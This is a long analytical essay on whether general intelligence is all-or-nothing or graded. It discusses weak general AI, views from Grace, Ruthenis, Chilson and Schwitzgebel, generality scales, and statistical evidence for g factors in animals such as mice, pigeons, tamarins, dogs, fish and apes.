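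A single rare variant can still have a large effect on the person who carries it. In *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026) note that rare variants in genes identified by earlier research lower test scores by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, while a common variant typically shifts scores by less than 0.1. Their own study of more than 455,000 people found 550 separate signals from common variants and 26 genes in which rare variants had a detectable effect.

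Rare, harmful mutations can seriously lower ability in particular people, but the ones researchers have counted explain little of the ordinary variation in ability. That weakens Grace's suggestion if she meant it to cover most differences between people. It weakens her wider conclusion less, because hundreds of common variants with tiny effects are also differences among copies of one design. An engineer might learn slightly more from these variants than from broken parts, since some could be small improvements.

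Another objection, from Slate Star Codex, is that the mutation argument leaves too much unexplained. Even if mutations account for the gap between an average person and Einstein, the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks immeasurably larger. That may be true, but Grace was arguing only that the similarity of human brains cannot show how large either gap is from an engineer's point of view. Three days after her first post, in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015), she accepted that a more careful argument from brains might succeed.

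A participant in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a LessWrong discussion, wondered what would happen if someone randomly damaged the architecture and training of a leading AI system. Comparing the damaged copies with older and smaller models would be a good test of whether the cause of weakness matters, because the damaged copies would be like impaired humans, while the other models would be weak for other reasons. If the two groups had the same overall score but failed at different things, Grace's distinction would hold among AI systems too.

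### Familiar and strange intelligence

Grace's arguments give a reason to expect a weak AI to differ from an impaired human, but they do not show how it would differ. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel have tried to describe the difference.

The idea began with Schwitzgebel's doctoral student Chilson. Schwitzgebel explained in *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023) that the world is too complicated for any limited mind to work out in full, so every mind takes shortcuts. A Go player cannot follow every possible line of play and has to look for rough patterns. Different shortcuts fail in different situations. Against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made moves that no skilled human would have made, and some of them helped it win. In the one game it lost, it made mistakes that simple programs typically make and experts know how to avoid. An AI whose shortcuts differ greatly from ours should do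 far better than people at some things and make what look like stupid mistakes at others.

People's own shortcuts look more reliable than they are, because people arrange the world to suit those shortcuts. Schwitzgebel mentions headlights, lane markings and evenly coloured roads, which make driving easier for human eyes. If engineers designed roads for driverless cars, the cars would make fewer mistakes that seem stupid to us.

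In their 2026 paper, Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and artificial intelligence "strange". An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. It can be familiar outwardly, by behaving as we do, or inwardly, by producing that behaviour through the same mechanisms.

One of Schwitzgebel's own projects shows that a model can answer much as a person would on one task, even though it works very differently from a human brain. He and two colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 further training on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put the same philosophical questions to the model and to Dennett. Schwitzgebel reports that experts in philosophy often couldn't tell the two sets of answers apart.

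By these definitions, most people with an intellectual disability have a fairly familiar intelligence, while a weak general AI would probably have a strange one. We can't be certain, because a different architecture is a reason to expect different mistakes, but we don't know which ones. A reader of *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* had expected AI to be too precise a calculator to use rough human categories easily, and was surprised to find language models as bad at calculation as people. Systems that learn from human writing may pick up some human weaknesses along with human knowledge.

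Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that combines extreme abilities with serious deficits, and she includes today's chatbots. They can write ten pages in seconds, which no person can do, but they invent facts and tend to agree with whatever the user believes. They count as general intelligences by her standard, as do dogs and octopuses.

Chatbots are not what Schneider calls "strict AGI", a system that behaves like a normal human on cognitive tasks. To become one, a chatbot would have to lose its superhuman abilities as well as gain the ones it lacks, and Schneider sees no reason for a designer to weaken a system just to meet a definition. Grace made a similar point in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015). If an AI's skills develop at different rates, it will be far above human level at some of them by the time it reaches human level at all of them. For the same reason,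 a general AI that is still weaker than people overall will probably be better than they are at something.

"Savant" is an awkward name for such systems. It comes from savant syndrome, in which a person has a cognitive or developmental disability and also an extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that many autistic people object to the idea because it has encouraged a stereotype of them. The comparison can also mislead people about machines. A stranger can safely assume a great deal about what a human savant can do, because the savant has a human brain and nearly everything that comes with one, but can't make the same assumptions about a chatbot.

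### Why human tests can misjudge other minds

An IQ test samples only a small part of what a person can do. Hill and colleagues measured general intelligence with only four tests, which covered vocabulary, memory for what people had heard, listing words beginning with a given letter, and matching symbols to digits. The common factor, g, accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in scores. When abilities correlate like this, a tester can learn something about the untested ones from the tested ones.

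Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends IQ as a way of studying differences between people, but in *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence* he calls g "completely irrelevant to AI" because it describes only how humans differ from one another.

According to Schneider, GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. An admissions officer could assume that a human applicant with that score knew a hot pan would be cool by the next day. But when Schwitzgebel tried an example of this kind on GPT-4 in October 2023, borrowed from the physicist Sean Carroll, GPT-4's answer seemed not to account for the pan having cooled. The LSAT has no questions about pans because any person who can do well on it already knows such things, so GPT-4's high score gave no assurance that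 it had some very simple knowledge.

A test can also underrate a mind unlike a human's. Raven's matrices use pictures, so a system that reasons well but sees poorly will get a low score. A tester used to people with good eyesight might attribute that score to poor reasoning.

The pan example doesn't show that GPT-4's exam result meant nothing, either. Critics of AI have often drawn that kind of conclusion about image classifiers, programs that label pictures. These programs can mislabel a picture after researchers change it too slightly for people to notice. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, compared such programs to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people cannot see.

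Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a ridiculous mistake by itself reveals only a blind spot. People have blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, but nobody takes this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

The comparison with optical illusions is convincing for a single error, but less so as errors accumulate, because illusions affect only a small part of what people see, and anyone who doubts their eyes can measure the lines. If every failure counted as a blind spot, no number of failures could show that a system was narrow. A tester therefore needs to know how many simple tasks the system fails and whether it can correct its mistakes with a hint or a second look. A system that fails most simple tasks, even with help, is probably narrow.

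### How much design does a weak general mind need?

People with mild intellectual disabilities learn to read, cook and hold down jobs, and can learn a far wider range of things than any chimpanzee. This doesn't necessarily mean that general intelligence needs only a modest design, or that a weak version would be fairly easy to build.

Grace's cars illustrate the problem with this reasoning. A person with a disability has nearly all the design of an able human brain, so we can't infer from that person's abilities how much of the design could be left out. An engineer starting from nothing might need most of those two centuries to build even the slow car. Likewise, a weak general AI could require almost as many discoveries as a strong one, and so might appear only shortly before it.

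A general mind that need not resemble a human one is not therefore easy to build. More designs might work, but vastly more would not, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument does not include an estimate of how hard it is to find a good one.

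## Is general intelligence all or nothing?

How early a weak general AI could appear depends partly on whether an incomplete design for general intelligence is useful. Some people think it isn't, because they believe a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, as a number is either prime or not. The most developed version of this view still allows for weak general minds, even though the view seems to rule them out.

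That version comes from *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong essay by Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety. Ruthenis expects making advanced AI safe to be extremely hard, and traces this pessimism to the belief that a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between". "AGI" here means any machine with general intelligence, whether or not it performs at human level.

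### The argument for a single core

One of Ruthenis's two opening analogies is Turing-completeness. A computing system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it could run any program that any other computer can run. A pocket calculator that only adds and multiplies isn't Turing-complete, and making it faster wouldn't change that. So at least one important ability is all or nothing.

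The other analogy comes from probability theory. If you want to express your beliefs as numbers and revise them as evidence comes in, only the rules of probability meet certain modest conditions, such as giving the same answer by any valid route. Some other mental tasks may also have only one correct method.

Ruthenis argues that human intelligence resembles both. People can model anything by treating a group of parts as a new whole, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. A market follows different rules from a single trader, but people can learn those rules too. Some systems are too complicated to hold in one's head, but pen and paper help. Ruthenis therefore thinks people are limited in how much they can model at once, but not in what kinds of things they can model.

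Any broadly capable agent would need the same ability, because the world is far too big for a mind within it to model completely. The agent has to rely on simplified models, which are very different for molecules than for diplomacy, and it can't know in advance what kind the next problem will need.

The general-intelligence core is whatever part of a mind lets it plan with any model it builds. Ruthenis gives noughts and crosses as an example. Suppose you completely forgot the game, then someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think before you played a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily without practice, because you could work out from the rules that the centre square is worth taking.

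Ruthenis thinks language models lack this core. A model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2. Ruthenis thinks it does this by putting the word into a template it already has for sums with variables. On this account, the model has templates for philosophy, physics and nearly everything else people write about, but it can't create new ones. Ruthenis put the chance that GPT-4 had even a weak core at under 2 per cent. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI.

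### How a core could exist and still be weak

A complete core might still do very little. It might have hardly any computing power, or the mind might seldom use it, as people seldom think hard about routine tasks. Habits and instincts might override it, or the mind might not have learned to direct it well. Ruthenis points out that humans with modern-sized brains spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they founded civilisations.

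Ruthenis therefore argues that the mechanism jumps when the core comes together, but visible ability jumps later, once the core has enough resources and influence to change what the system does. Between the two jumps, the system is a weak general intelligence. So even if generality is all or nothing, strength need not be, and Yudkowsky's claim that a system can have one without the other still holds.

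This stage might be extremely short. Developers already train language models with far more computing power than the minimum a core would need, so a new core might go from weak to superhuman within a few steps of a training run. The core might also grow out of a planning system that already had plenty of memory and authority. Ruthenis's best guess is that a core would be powerful from the start, and that even a weak one would teach researchers little, because habits would still control most of the system's behaviour.

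### What the analogies leave out

In a comment on Ruthenis's essay, cfoster0 objected that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Rule 110, for example, is a row of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell that is off turns on if its right-hand neighbour is on, and a cell that is on stays on unless both its neighbours are on. With a long enough row and the right starting pattern, this rule can carry out any computation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding a starting pattern that does something useful.

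Turing-completeness also assumes unlimited memory, which no brain or computer has. Another reader saw a sharp line between Turing-complete minds and lesser ones only when imagining infinite memory. Among actual minds, this reader saw a wide range of ability, and went back and forth between doubting that humans have general intelligence and believing that most animals have it.

Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite, and that a general mind also needs a planner that can use any model it builds, however unfamiliar. According to cfoster0, researchers have had such planners for years. AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, plans with every model a computer could run, but practical approximations of it have not brought matching improvements in results. cfoster0 thinks most progress comes from better concepts to plan with, which accumulate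 gradually. Ruthenis agreed that a planner is of little use without a large stock of concepts, and said this explains why nobody discovered the core by hand decades ago.

That reply makes the theory more believable but weakens the analogy. If a core needs plenty of memory and concepts before it is useful, its practical value depends on how much of each it has. Turing-completeness also gives no reason why a planner must be able to use either every new model or none. A planner might be able to use most kinds of model but not others.

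The analogy with probability has a similar gap. There may be only one fully correct set of rules, but exact calculation is too slow for most real problems, so people and machines have to approximate. Some approximations are better than others.

### Generality by degrees

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the generality of AI agents on a scale with five levels above zero. They thought that simply dividing agents into narrow and general was too coarse for forecasting the agents' impact.

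| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
| G.1 | One task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level of generality as ChatGPT-3.5, although they judge that it can pursue more complex goals. On their scale, then, a system can become more capable without becoming more general. It is less clear where the scale would place the imaginary machine that learns every school subject like a ten-year-old. The machine might reach G.4, but only if meeting a ten-year-old's standard counts as success.

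These levels don't refute Ruthenis, because a scale can have a sharp threshold. For example, temperature varies continuously, but water freezes at a specific temperature.

The better argument for thinking in degrees is the practical one that an AI may generalise well enough to matter long before it can generalise to everything. For example, a system that could learn any laboratory technique from a manual might transform chemistry, even if it could never learn to tell a joke. Anyone worried about its effects on chemistry would not need to know whether it had a complete core.

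Some people make general intelligence all or nothing by definition. A commenter on *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post, held that an AI is "unambiguously narrow" if there is any computer task that a typical human can do and the AI can't. A system that managed 9,999 out of 10,000 such tasks would then count as narrow, just as a chess program does. Any pass mark creates a sharp line, and this one isn't fixed. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human-level" to name a definite standard.

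A gradual change can also produce a real threshold. Another of Ruthenis's readers compared general intelligence to the sum of a geometric series, and noted its likeness to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each new idea leads on average to r further ideas. One idea then produces 1/(1 − r) ideas in total, counting itself, which is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the total has no limit. If minds work like this, Ruthenis is right that there is a threshold, but a mind just below it would still be very useful.

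### No single ability to have

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that general intelligence is a single thing that a mind either has or lacks. They write that all intelligences "are narrow in some ways and have some degree of generality", with no sharp break between narrow and general. An agent can be good at achieving one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at others, so intelligence varies along a huge number of dimensions. For example, human vision requires a lot of intelligence, but they see no clear reason to think that vision and solving verbal puzzles are part of a single ability.

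They add that people can achieve their goals in very few places, and would fail almost immediately in the deep sea or interstellar space. This example is weak, because people would fail there for lack of air rather than lack of intelligence. Given time and materials, people build submarines, which is good evidence of general intelligence.

The argument from many dimensions is stronger. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give good reasons to doubt that one number can describe how general a mind is. But the argument is about performance, and a single mechanism could still be responsible for a mind's generality. That mechanism could produce uneven abilities if it were combined with good vision, a poor memory and patchy training.

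Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, showed how specialists could come out ahead of general minds in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He imagined three separate kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. A mind's power is the three scores multiplied together, so a very low score in any of them is a serious handicap. He then supposed that three minds were equally hard to build:

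- (10, 10, 10), with a power of 1,000
- (20, 20, 5), with a power of 2,000
- (100, 5, 5), with a power of 2,500

The most lopsided mind is the most powerful, even though the formula favours balance. Combining specialists might not help either. Armstrong supposed that combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) could give only (21, 21, 5). The combined mind would have a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 of either mind alone.

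The result depends entirely on the resources each mind requires. If every point required the same amount, 30 points could produce a (10, 10, 10) mind with a power of 1,000 or a (20, 5, 5) mind with a power of 500. Armstrong had no measurements of the resources actually required and was describing a possibility.

Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, thought human history counted against the idea that specialists are much more effective than generalists. People have learned to be chemical engineers and programmers, although evolution never produced a species specialised for either job. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, so humans could succeed without being very general. He concluded that the most dangerous AI might combine a bare minimum of general intelligence with one overwhelming strength. Such a system would be a weak general intelligence in most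 respects.

If general intelligence comes from a single source, abilities should tend to rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for this pattern by treating language models like people taking an intelligence test. Among 19 models with scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for people. On a set of four tests, the factor's share was 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent for those released from September 2024 onwards, by which time developers had begun building models specialised for reasoning.

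The fall is weak evidence that abilities are separating, because the last figure comes from only four models. The 90 per cent is also weak evidence for a core. Newer models were better at almost everything, so any two skills would have risen together, just as height and vocabulary both increase as children grow. Krakauer makes a similar point and warns that a statistical factor need not be a single ability that causes the scores.

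### Are humans general?

Ruthenis uses humans as proof that a general core can exist, so the argument would lose this proof if humans weren't general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argue that they aren't in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). In their view, humans adapt extremely well to the kinds of tasks they evolved for and badly to most others, but feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Because computers beat him easily, the researchers conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

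Compared with a chess computer, a human is a weak general intelligence. Humans play chess worse than the computer does, but evolution didn't prepare them for chess, and they can still learn it along with thousands of other games.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have defended the idea that human intelligence is general by comparing brains to Turing machines. They say a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if this is true, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but no finite mind could meet their standard for generality, so that standard can't explain what separates people from chimpanzees.

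They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others when you average over every possible problem. Suppose a program sees three binary digits and must guess the fourth. If all 16 four-digit sequences are equally likely, every strategy is right half the time. But the real world has patterns, and the theorem counts patternless problems as heavily as orderly ones. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, makes this point, though he too regards humans as specialists.

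Armstrong noted that people would be hopeless at a similar test, predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen computer program would do. Wei Dai answered that nothing with limited computing power could pass it.

Yampolskiy has a clearer standard, under which an agent is general only if it can learn anything another agent can learn. Some narrow programs can estimate from a photograph of the retina whether a person smokes, or recover a password from the sound of typing. No unaided human can do either, so humans are not general by this standard.

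He also quotes a thought experiment from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If someone shuffled them at random, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well as it otherwise would. This is good evidence that human vision depends on specialised wiring. But neighbouring points in a picture tend to have similar brightness, so a programmer might be able to work out the original order and build a device to unscramble the signal.

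The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether tools count. Ruthenis allows pen and paper, while Yampolskiy considers people without computers. If tools count, it is hard to name a pattern that people could never study, and people did build the programs that read retinas. Without tools, humans have many gaps in what they can learn. Yampolskiy also suggests making "enough time" more definite by treating a task as impossible for humans if learning it would take more than 120 years.

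### What would tell a core from a gradual ability?

If people lacked general intelligence, Ruthenis would expect other animals to baffle them. People would see octopuses carry out plans that worked and have no way of understanding why. Instead, people seem able to make sense of any animal's behaviour. cfoster0 replied that animals did baffle people at first, and that people came to understand them gradually, as they developed language and better tools and passed on what they knew. Both theories predict that people would eventually understand octopuses, so this evidence doesn't favour either one.

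A sudden improvement in AI wouldn't settle the question either, because a gradual process like the chain of ideas could produce a jump. A new core might also start weak and strengthen slowly, so ability would rise smoothly.

It would be more useful to study how an AI learns things that are new to it. In the comments, Ruthenis suggested training a model on an obscure branch of mathematics, using only work from before a certain date, and then guiding it through the later discoveries in small steps. To reach the end, the model would have to keep building on ideas it had just formed. If generality is gradual, each new generation of models should get somewhat further. If generality needs a core, successive generations should get stuck as soon as they have to use their own new ideas, until a model with a core gets much further.

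A weak core complicates this test, because a model that has one might also get stuck for lack of memory. Testers could give each model more time and somewhere to keep notes, which should help a model with a weak core a great deal and a model without one very little. Testers should also repeat the test in unrelated fields, because a model with a core should be able to build on its own ideas in all of them, while a model with a collection of separate abilities might do so in only a few.

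Ruthenis's later forecast, *A Bear Case*, suggests another test. It predicts that training language models to reason will not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". If models trained only on checkable problems became much better at, say, judging historical evidence, that would count against the forecast. Success in mathematics doesn't, since a computer can check a proof.

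The most direct evidence would come from inside a model. If researchers found parts that it used whenever it learned something unfamiliar, they could switch them off and see whether it lost the ability to learn new things while keeping its old skills. Damage to an ordinary shared memory could have the same effect, so to test whether the ability was all or nothing, researchers would also need to weaken those parts a little at a time. A steady decline in learning would favour a gradual ability, while a sudden collapse in every field at once would favour Ruthenis's view.

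## Do animals have weaker forms of general intelligence?

If general intelligence comes in degrees, other animals are the obvious place to look for weaker forms of it. Most researchers have used Spearman's approach, giving a group of animals several kinds of test and checking whether the ones that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. They have found a general factor in mice, dogs and several other species, but it measures how animals of one species differ from each other. Looking at what an animal can do and learn is a better way to find out whether its mind is broad.

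There are good reasons to expect animals to have no general intelligence. A digger wasp interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva has to start the whole routine again. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, explain why natural selection might favour such built-in routines, or modules. A module solves a recurring problem quickly, and evolution can add one without disturbing the others. General learning is slow, may need a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and less reliably produces behaviour that helps the animal survive. Burkart and her co-authors therefore start by assuming that an animal's mind consists only of modules, and ask whether the evidence is strong enough to reject this.

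### Extracting a general factor

Suppose a researcher gives five tests to 60 mice. The researcher first calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the scores are unrelated. The researcher then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from mouse to mouse. A test's correlation with this component is its loading, and the average of the squared loadings is the share of the variance that the component explains. If all the loadings are positive and the share is large, researchers usually call the component a g factor. In people, g typically explains about 40 per cent of the variance.

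That percentage is easy to misread, because the first component explains something even when the tests have nothing in common. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation, r, and r is not negative, the share is:

r + (1 − r)/k

| Number of tests | Share if r = 0 | Share if r = 0.185 | Share if r = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 48% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 42% |

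A figure of 40 per cent therefore implies a much higher average correlation when it comes from many tests than when it comes from a few. With 15 tests, about as many as a full human IQ test includes, the average correlation is about 0.36, compared with only 0.2 for four tests. Small samples inflate the figure further, because the weights are fitted to the particular animals tested. Some researchers instead use factor analysis, a related method that tries to exclude variation specific to each test, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

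Even a very strong g factor would not show that any one animal is broad. If a set of wind-up toys can all walk, drum and nod, and those with stronger springs do all three better, the set has a strong general factor, though no toy can learn anything. In animals, good health, hunger or boldness could likewise raise scores on every task. Broad ability can also exist without a g factor. A hundred identical copies of a gifted person could each learn almost anything, but their scores would hardly differ, so there would be no g factor to find.

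### Species that seem to have a g factor

The evidence is most consistent in mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues have repeatedly tested mice on a set of five learning tasks, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that one factor explained 38 to 43 per cent of the variance in these experiments. If those figures come from principal components, the average correlation between the five tasks was at most 0.23 to 0.29, so their similarity to the human figure doesn't show that the factor is as strong in mice. Mice that did well on the tasks also tended to have better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The same is true of people, which makes it less likely that the factor reflects only health or hunger.

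Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) object in *A Modular Mind* that mouse tests described as measuring diverse abilities are basically all spatial. If so, the factor might mainly be the ability to navigate.

Flaim and Blaisdell wanted tasks that were easier to compare with human ones. They tested 22 pigeons, aged from 1 to 18, in a box with a touchscreen:

- In an association task, the birds learned four arbitrary pairs, each made up of a picture of a food and a picture of an animal.
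- In a reversal task, they learned which of two coloured circles brought food, and then had to switch each time the experimenters swapped the rule.
- In a memory task, they saw a red or green circle and had to pick the matching colour after a delay of up to eight seconds.
- In a reaction-time task, they had to peck a circle when it lit up.

When all four tasks were included, the analysis of the pigeons' results produced two components of similar size rather than a single general factor. These explained 36 and 32 per cent of the variance, and reaction time counted negatively towards the larger one. When the researchers left out reaction time, the first component explained 44 or 45 per cent, depending on the stage of training, and every remaining measure counted positively towards it.

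Flaim and Blaisdell left reaction time out because the pigeon task could not separate the time a bird takes to decide from the time it takes to move, and older birds tended to be slower. In people, researchers can separate the two, and only decision time is consistently related to g. The factor that remains is less general than it sounds, because it mostly reflects memory and reversal. Two of its four measures come from the same memory task, and the association task had a loading of only 0.25 midway through training and 0.16 at the end. None of the correlations between different tasks was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and they say that 22 birds are too few.

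A study of cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, found a weaker result across a wider range of tasks. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) tested 22 tamarins on 11 tasks, including reaching around a transparent barrier, telling numbers apart and getting food out of a puzzle. Every task loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings ranged only from 0.25 to 0.54. The average loading was 0.35, which implies a correlation of about 0.12 between two typical tasks.

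Leaving out ties, the factor could still predict which of two tamarins would do better on a task 64.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the calculation on 10,000 sets of random scores, only about 2 per cent gave a higher figure. So the tamarins probably have a general factor, but it is a weak guide to how a particular monkey will do on a particular task. Grabbing a swinging raisin had the lowest loading on the factor. The highest was for a test in which the researchers put food behind one barrier five times in a row and then, in full view, put it behind another. That pattern fits a mental ability better than it fits general vigour.

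In a larger study, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) gave 129 pet dogs seven cognitive tasks. One task was to follow a pointing finger to hidden food, and another was to find the open side of a box after the experimenters moved it. In a third, the clicker game, a dog earned a piece of sausage each time it did something new. The researchers tested 72 of the dogs again within six months to see whether the pattern of results held.

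Bognár and colleagues found that dogs' test results fell into two groups, problem-solving and learning, with a common factor above both. Dogs that scored high on the common factor also did better on a separate learning task. Several earlier studies had reported that dogs have separate abilities and no general one, but Bognár and colleagues point out that these studies did not check whether the separate abilities were correlated. For now, they regard their own factor as a statistical construct. With only two groups beneath it, the factor adds little to the finding that good problem-solvers also tended to be good learners.

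### Cases that do not fit

Song sparrows' test scores produced two factors instead of one, and some tasks did not contribute to the first. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that the birds' scores may have been too inconsistent from year to year to show a general factor. The evidence for a general factor was no clearer in pheasants. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports weak correlations among four abilities, two of them negative. The first component explained 35 per cent of the variance, compared with the 25 per cent expected from four unrelated tests, and one ability contributed to it in the opposite direction from the other three.

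The clearest exception is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger fish. In *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish*, Aellen and colleagues (2021) tested wild-caught females on reversing a learned rule, taking a detour to food and comparing quantities. If the three tests were completely unrelated, each of the three principal components would explain 33.3 per cent of the variance. The components explained 38.5, 32.8 and 28.7 per cent, and the quantity test loaded negatively on the first.

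Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability*, reanalysed the data and reached the opposite conclusion. They ranked the fish on each test, averaged the ranks, and correlated each test with the average. These correlations were all positive, and the resulting factor explained 29.9 per cent of the variance with three tests and 19.3 per cent with four.

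This reanalysis doesn't support their conclusion. Each test is part of the average, so it will usually correlate positively with the average whatever the fish are like, just as each of three dice correlates positively with their average. If the tests were unrelated, the average would account for exactly a third of the variance with three tests and a quarter with four. The cleaner fish results fell below both figures, which can happen only if some of the tests were negatively correlated. Woodley of Menie and colleagues also cite stronger evidence from another species. A study of 80 Trinidadian guppies, which made better allowance for chance variation in each fish's performance, did find a general factor, so there is no reason to think that all fish lack one.

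Primates are a more important exception, because if any animals have a general intelligence like ours, apes should. Amici and colleagues combined results from 99 animals of seven species, including chimpanzees, gorillas and spider monkeys, on 17 tasks. The tasks covered four areas: self-control, memory, following hidden food as it moved, and choosing the cloth or string that would pull food within reach. Differences in how well species did overall accounted for 17 per cent of the variance. Species' particular strengths and weaknesses in the four areas accounted for another 17 per cent. Spider monkeys were the best at pulling in food and orangutans had the most self-control. Differences between individuals of the same species accounted for less than 4 per cent.

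That last figure doesn't show that individual apes and monkeys hardly differ, because each animal had only one to three attempts at many of the tasks, and luck could easily hide a lasting difference in ability. The other two figures are more informative, and they fit a mixture of general ability and specialised skills, with neither clearly dominant.

Comparisons of more species have favoured a general factor. An earlier analysis of published experiments ranked 24 groups of closely related primates. According to Banerjee and colleagues, a single general ranking predicted which of two groups would do better 85 per cent of the time. Amici and colleagues instead describe the 85 per cent as the share of variance explained, which would be a different and more impressive result. Either way, a factor that separates lemurs from apes may not explain why some chimpanzees are cleverer than others. In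 a study that Amici and colleagues cite, Esther Herrmann and others gave chimpanzees a wide range of physical and social tasks, and no single factor explained the differences between individuals.

### How strong is the general factor?

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive tests from many species. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At a correlation of 0.185, scores on one test account for about 3 per cent of the variation in scores on the other. They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

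Poirier and colleagues also criticise the statistics. Principal component analysis and similar methods reduce many scores to a few, and can produce misleading results when researchers apply them badly. As the table above shows, five tests with an average correlation of 0.185 can give a first component that explains 35 per cent of the variance, which a reader might mistake for something close to human g. Poirier and colleagues recommend analysing the separate scores together without first combining them. When they did this with data on related animals, they found genetic links between abilities that a combined score would have hidden.

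Woodley of Menie and colleagues reply that most animal tests are unreliable, and that unreliable tests always have low correlations. If a pigeon's score depends partly on whether a noise distracted it that morning, that score will be a poor guide to how it does on other tests. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 corresponds to a true one of 0.37. If both have a reliability of 0.25, it corresponds to 0.74, which would be remarkably high even among people.

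This is a serious objection, but unreliable measurement doesn't explain every weak correlation. The pigeons' reaction times had a reliability of about 0.95, and their later reversals had a reliability of 0.82. Midway through training, the two correlated at 0.22, and correcting for unreliability raises that only to about 0.25.

Reliable tests would provide better evidence. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities and predicted by developmental conditions*, Manuel Bohn and colleagues (2023) gave 43 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans the same five tasks every two weeks for a year and a half. Four of the tasks were reliable. Lasting characteristics, such as an ape's age and the group it lived in, predicted its scores better than passing events did. The apes' abilities were also correlated with one another, which suggests that they rely on some of the same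 mental processes. Testing a few dozen apes repeatedly can provide better evidence than testing many more once, but five tasks are too few to show how far any common ability extends.

### What might the factor be?

Even where a general factor is real, it may not be general intelligence. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". They accuse Burkart and colleagues of confusing a pattern in test scores with the mental processes that produce them. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar objection in their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

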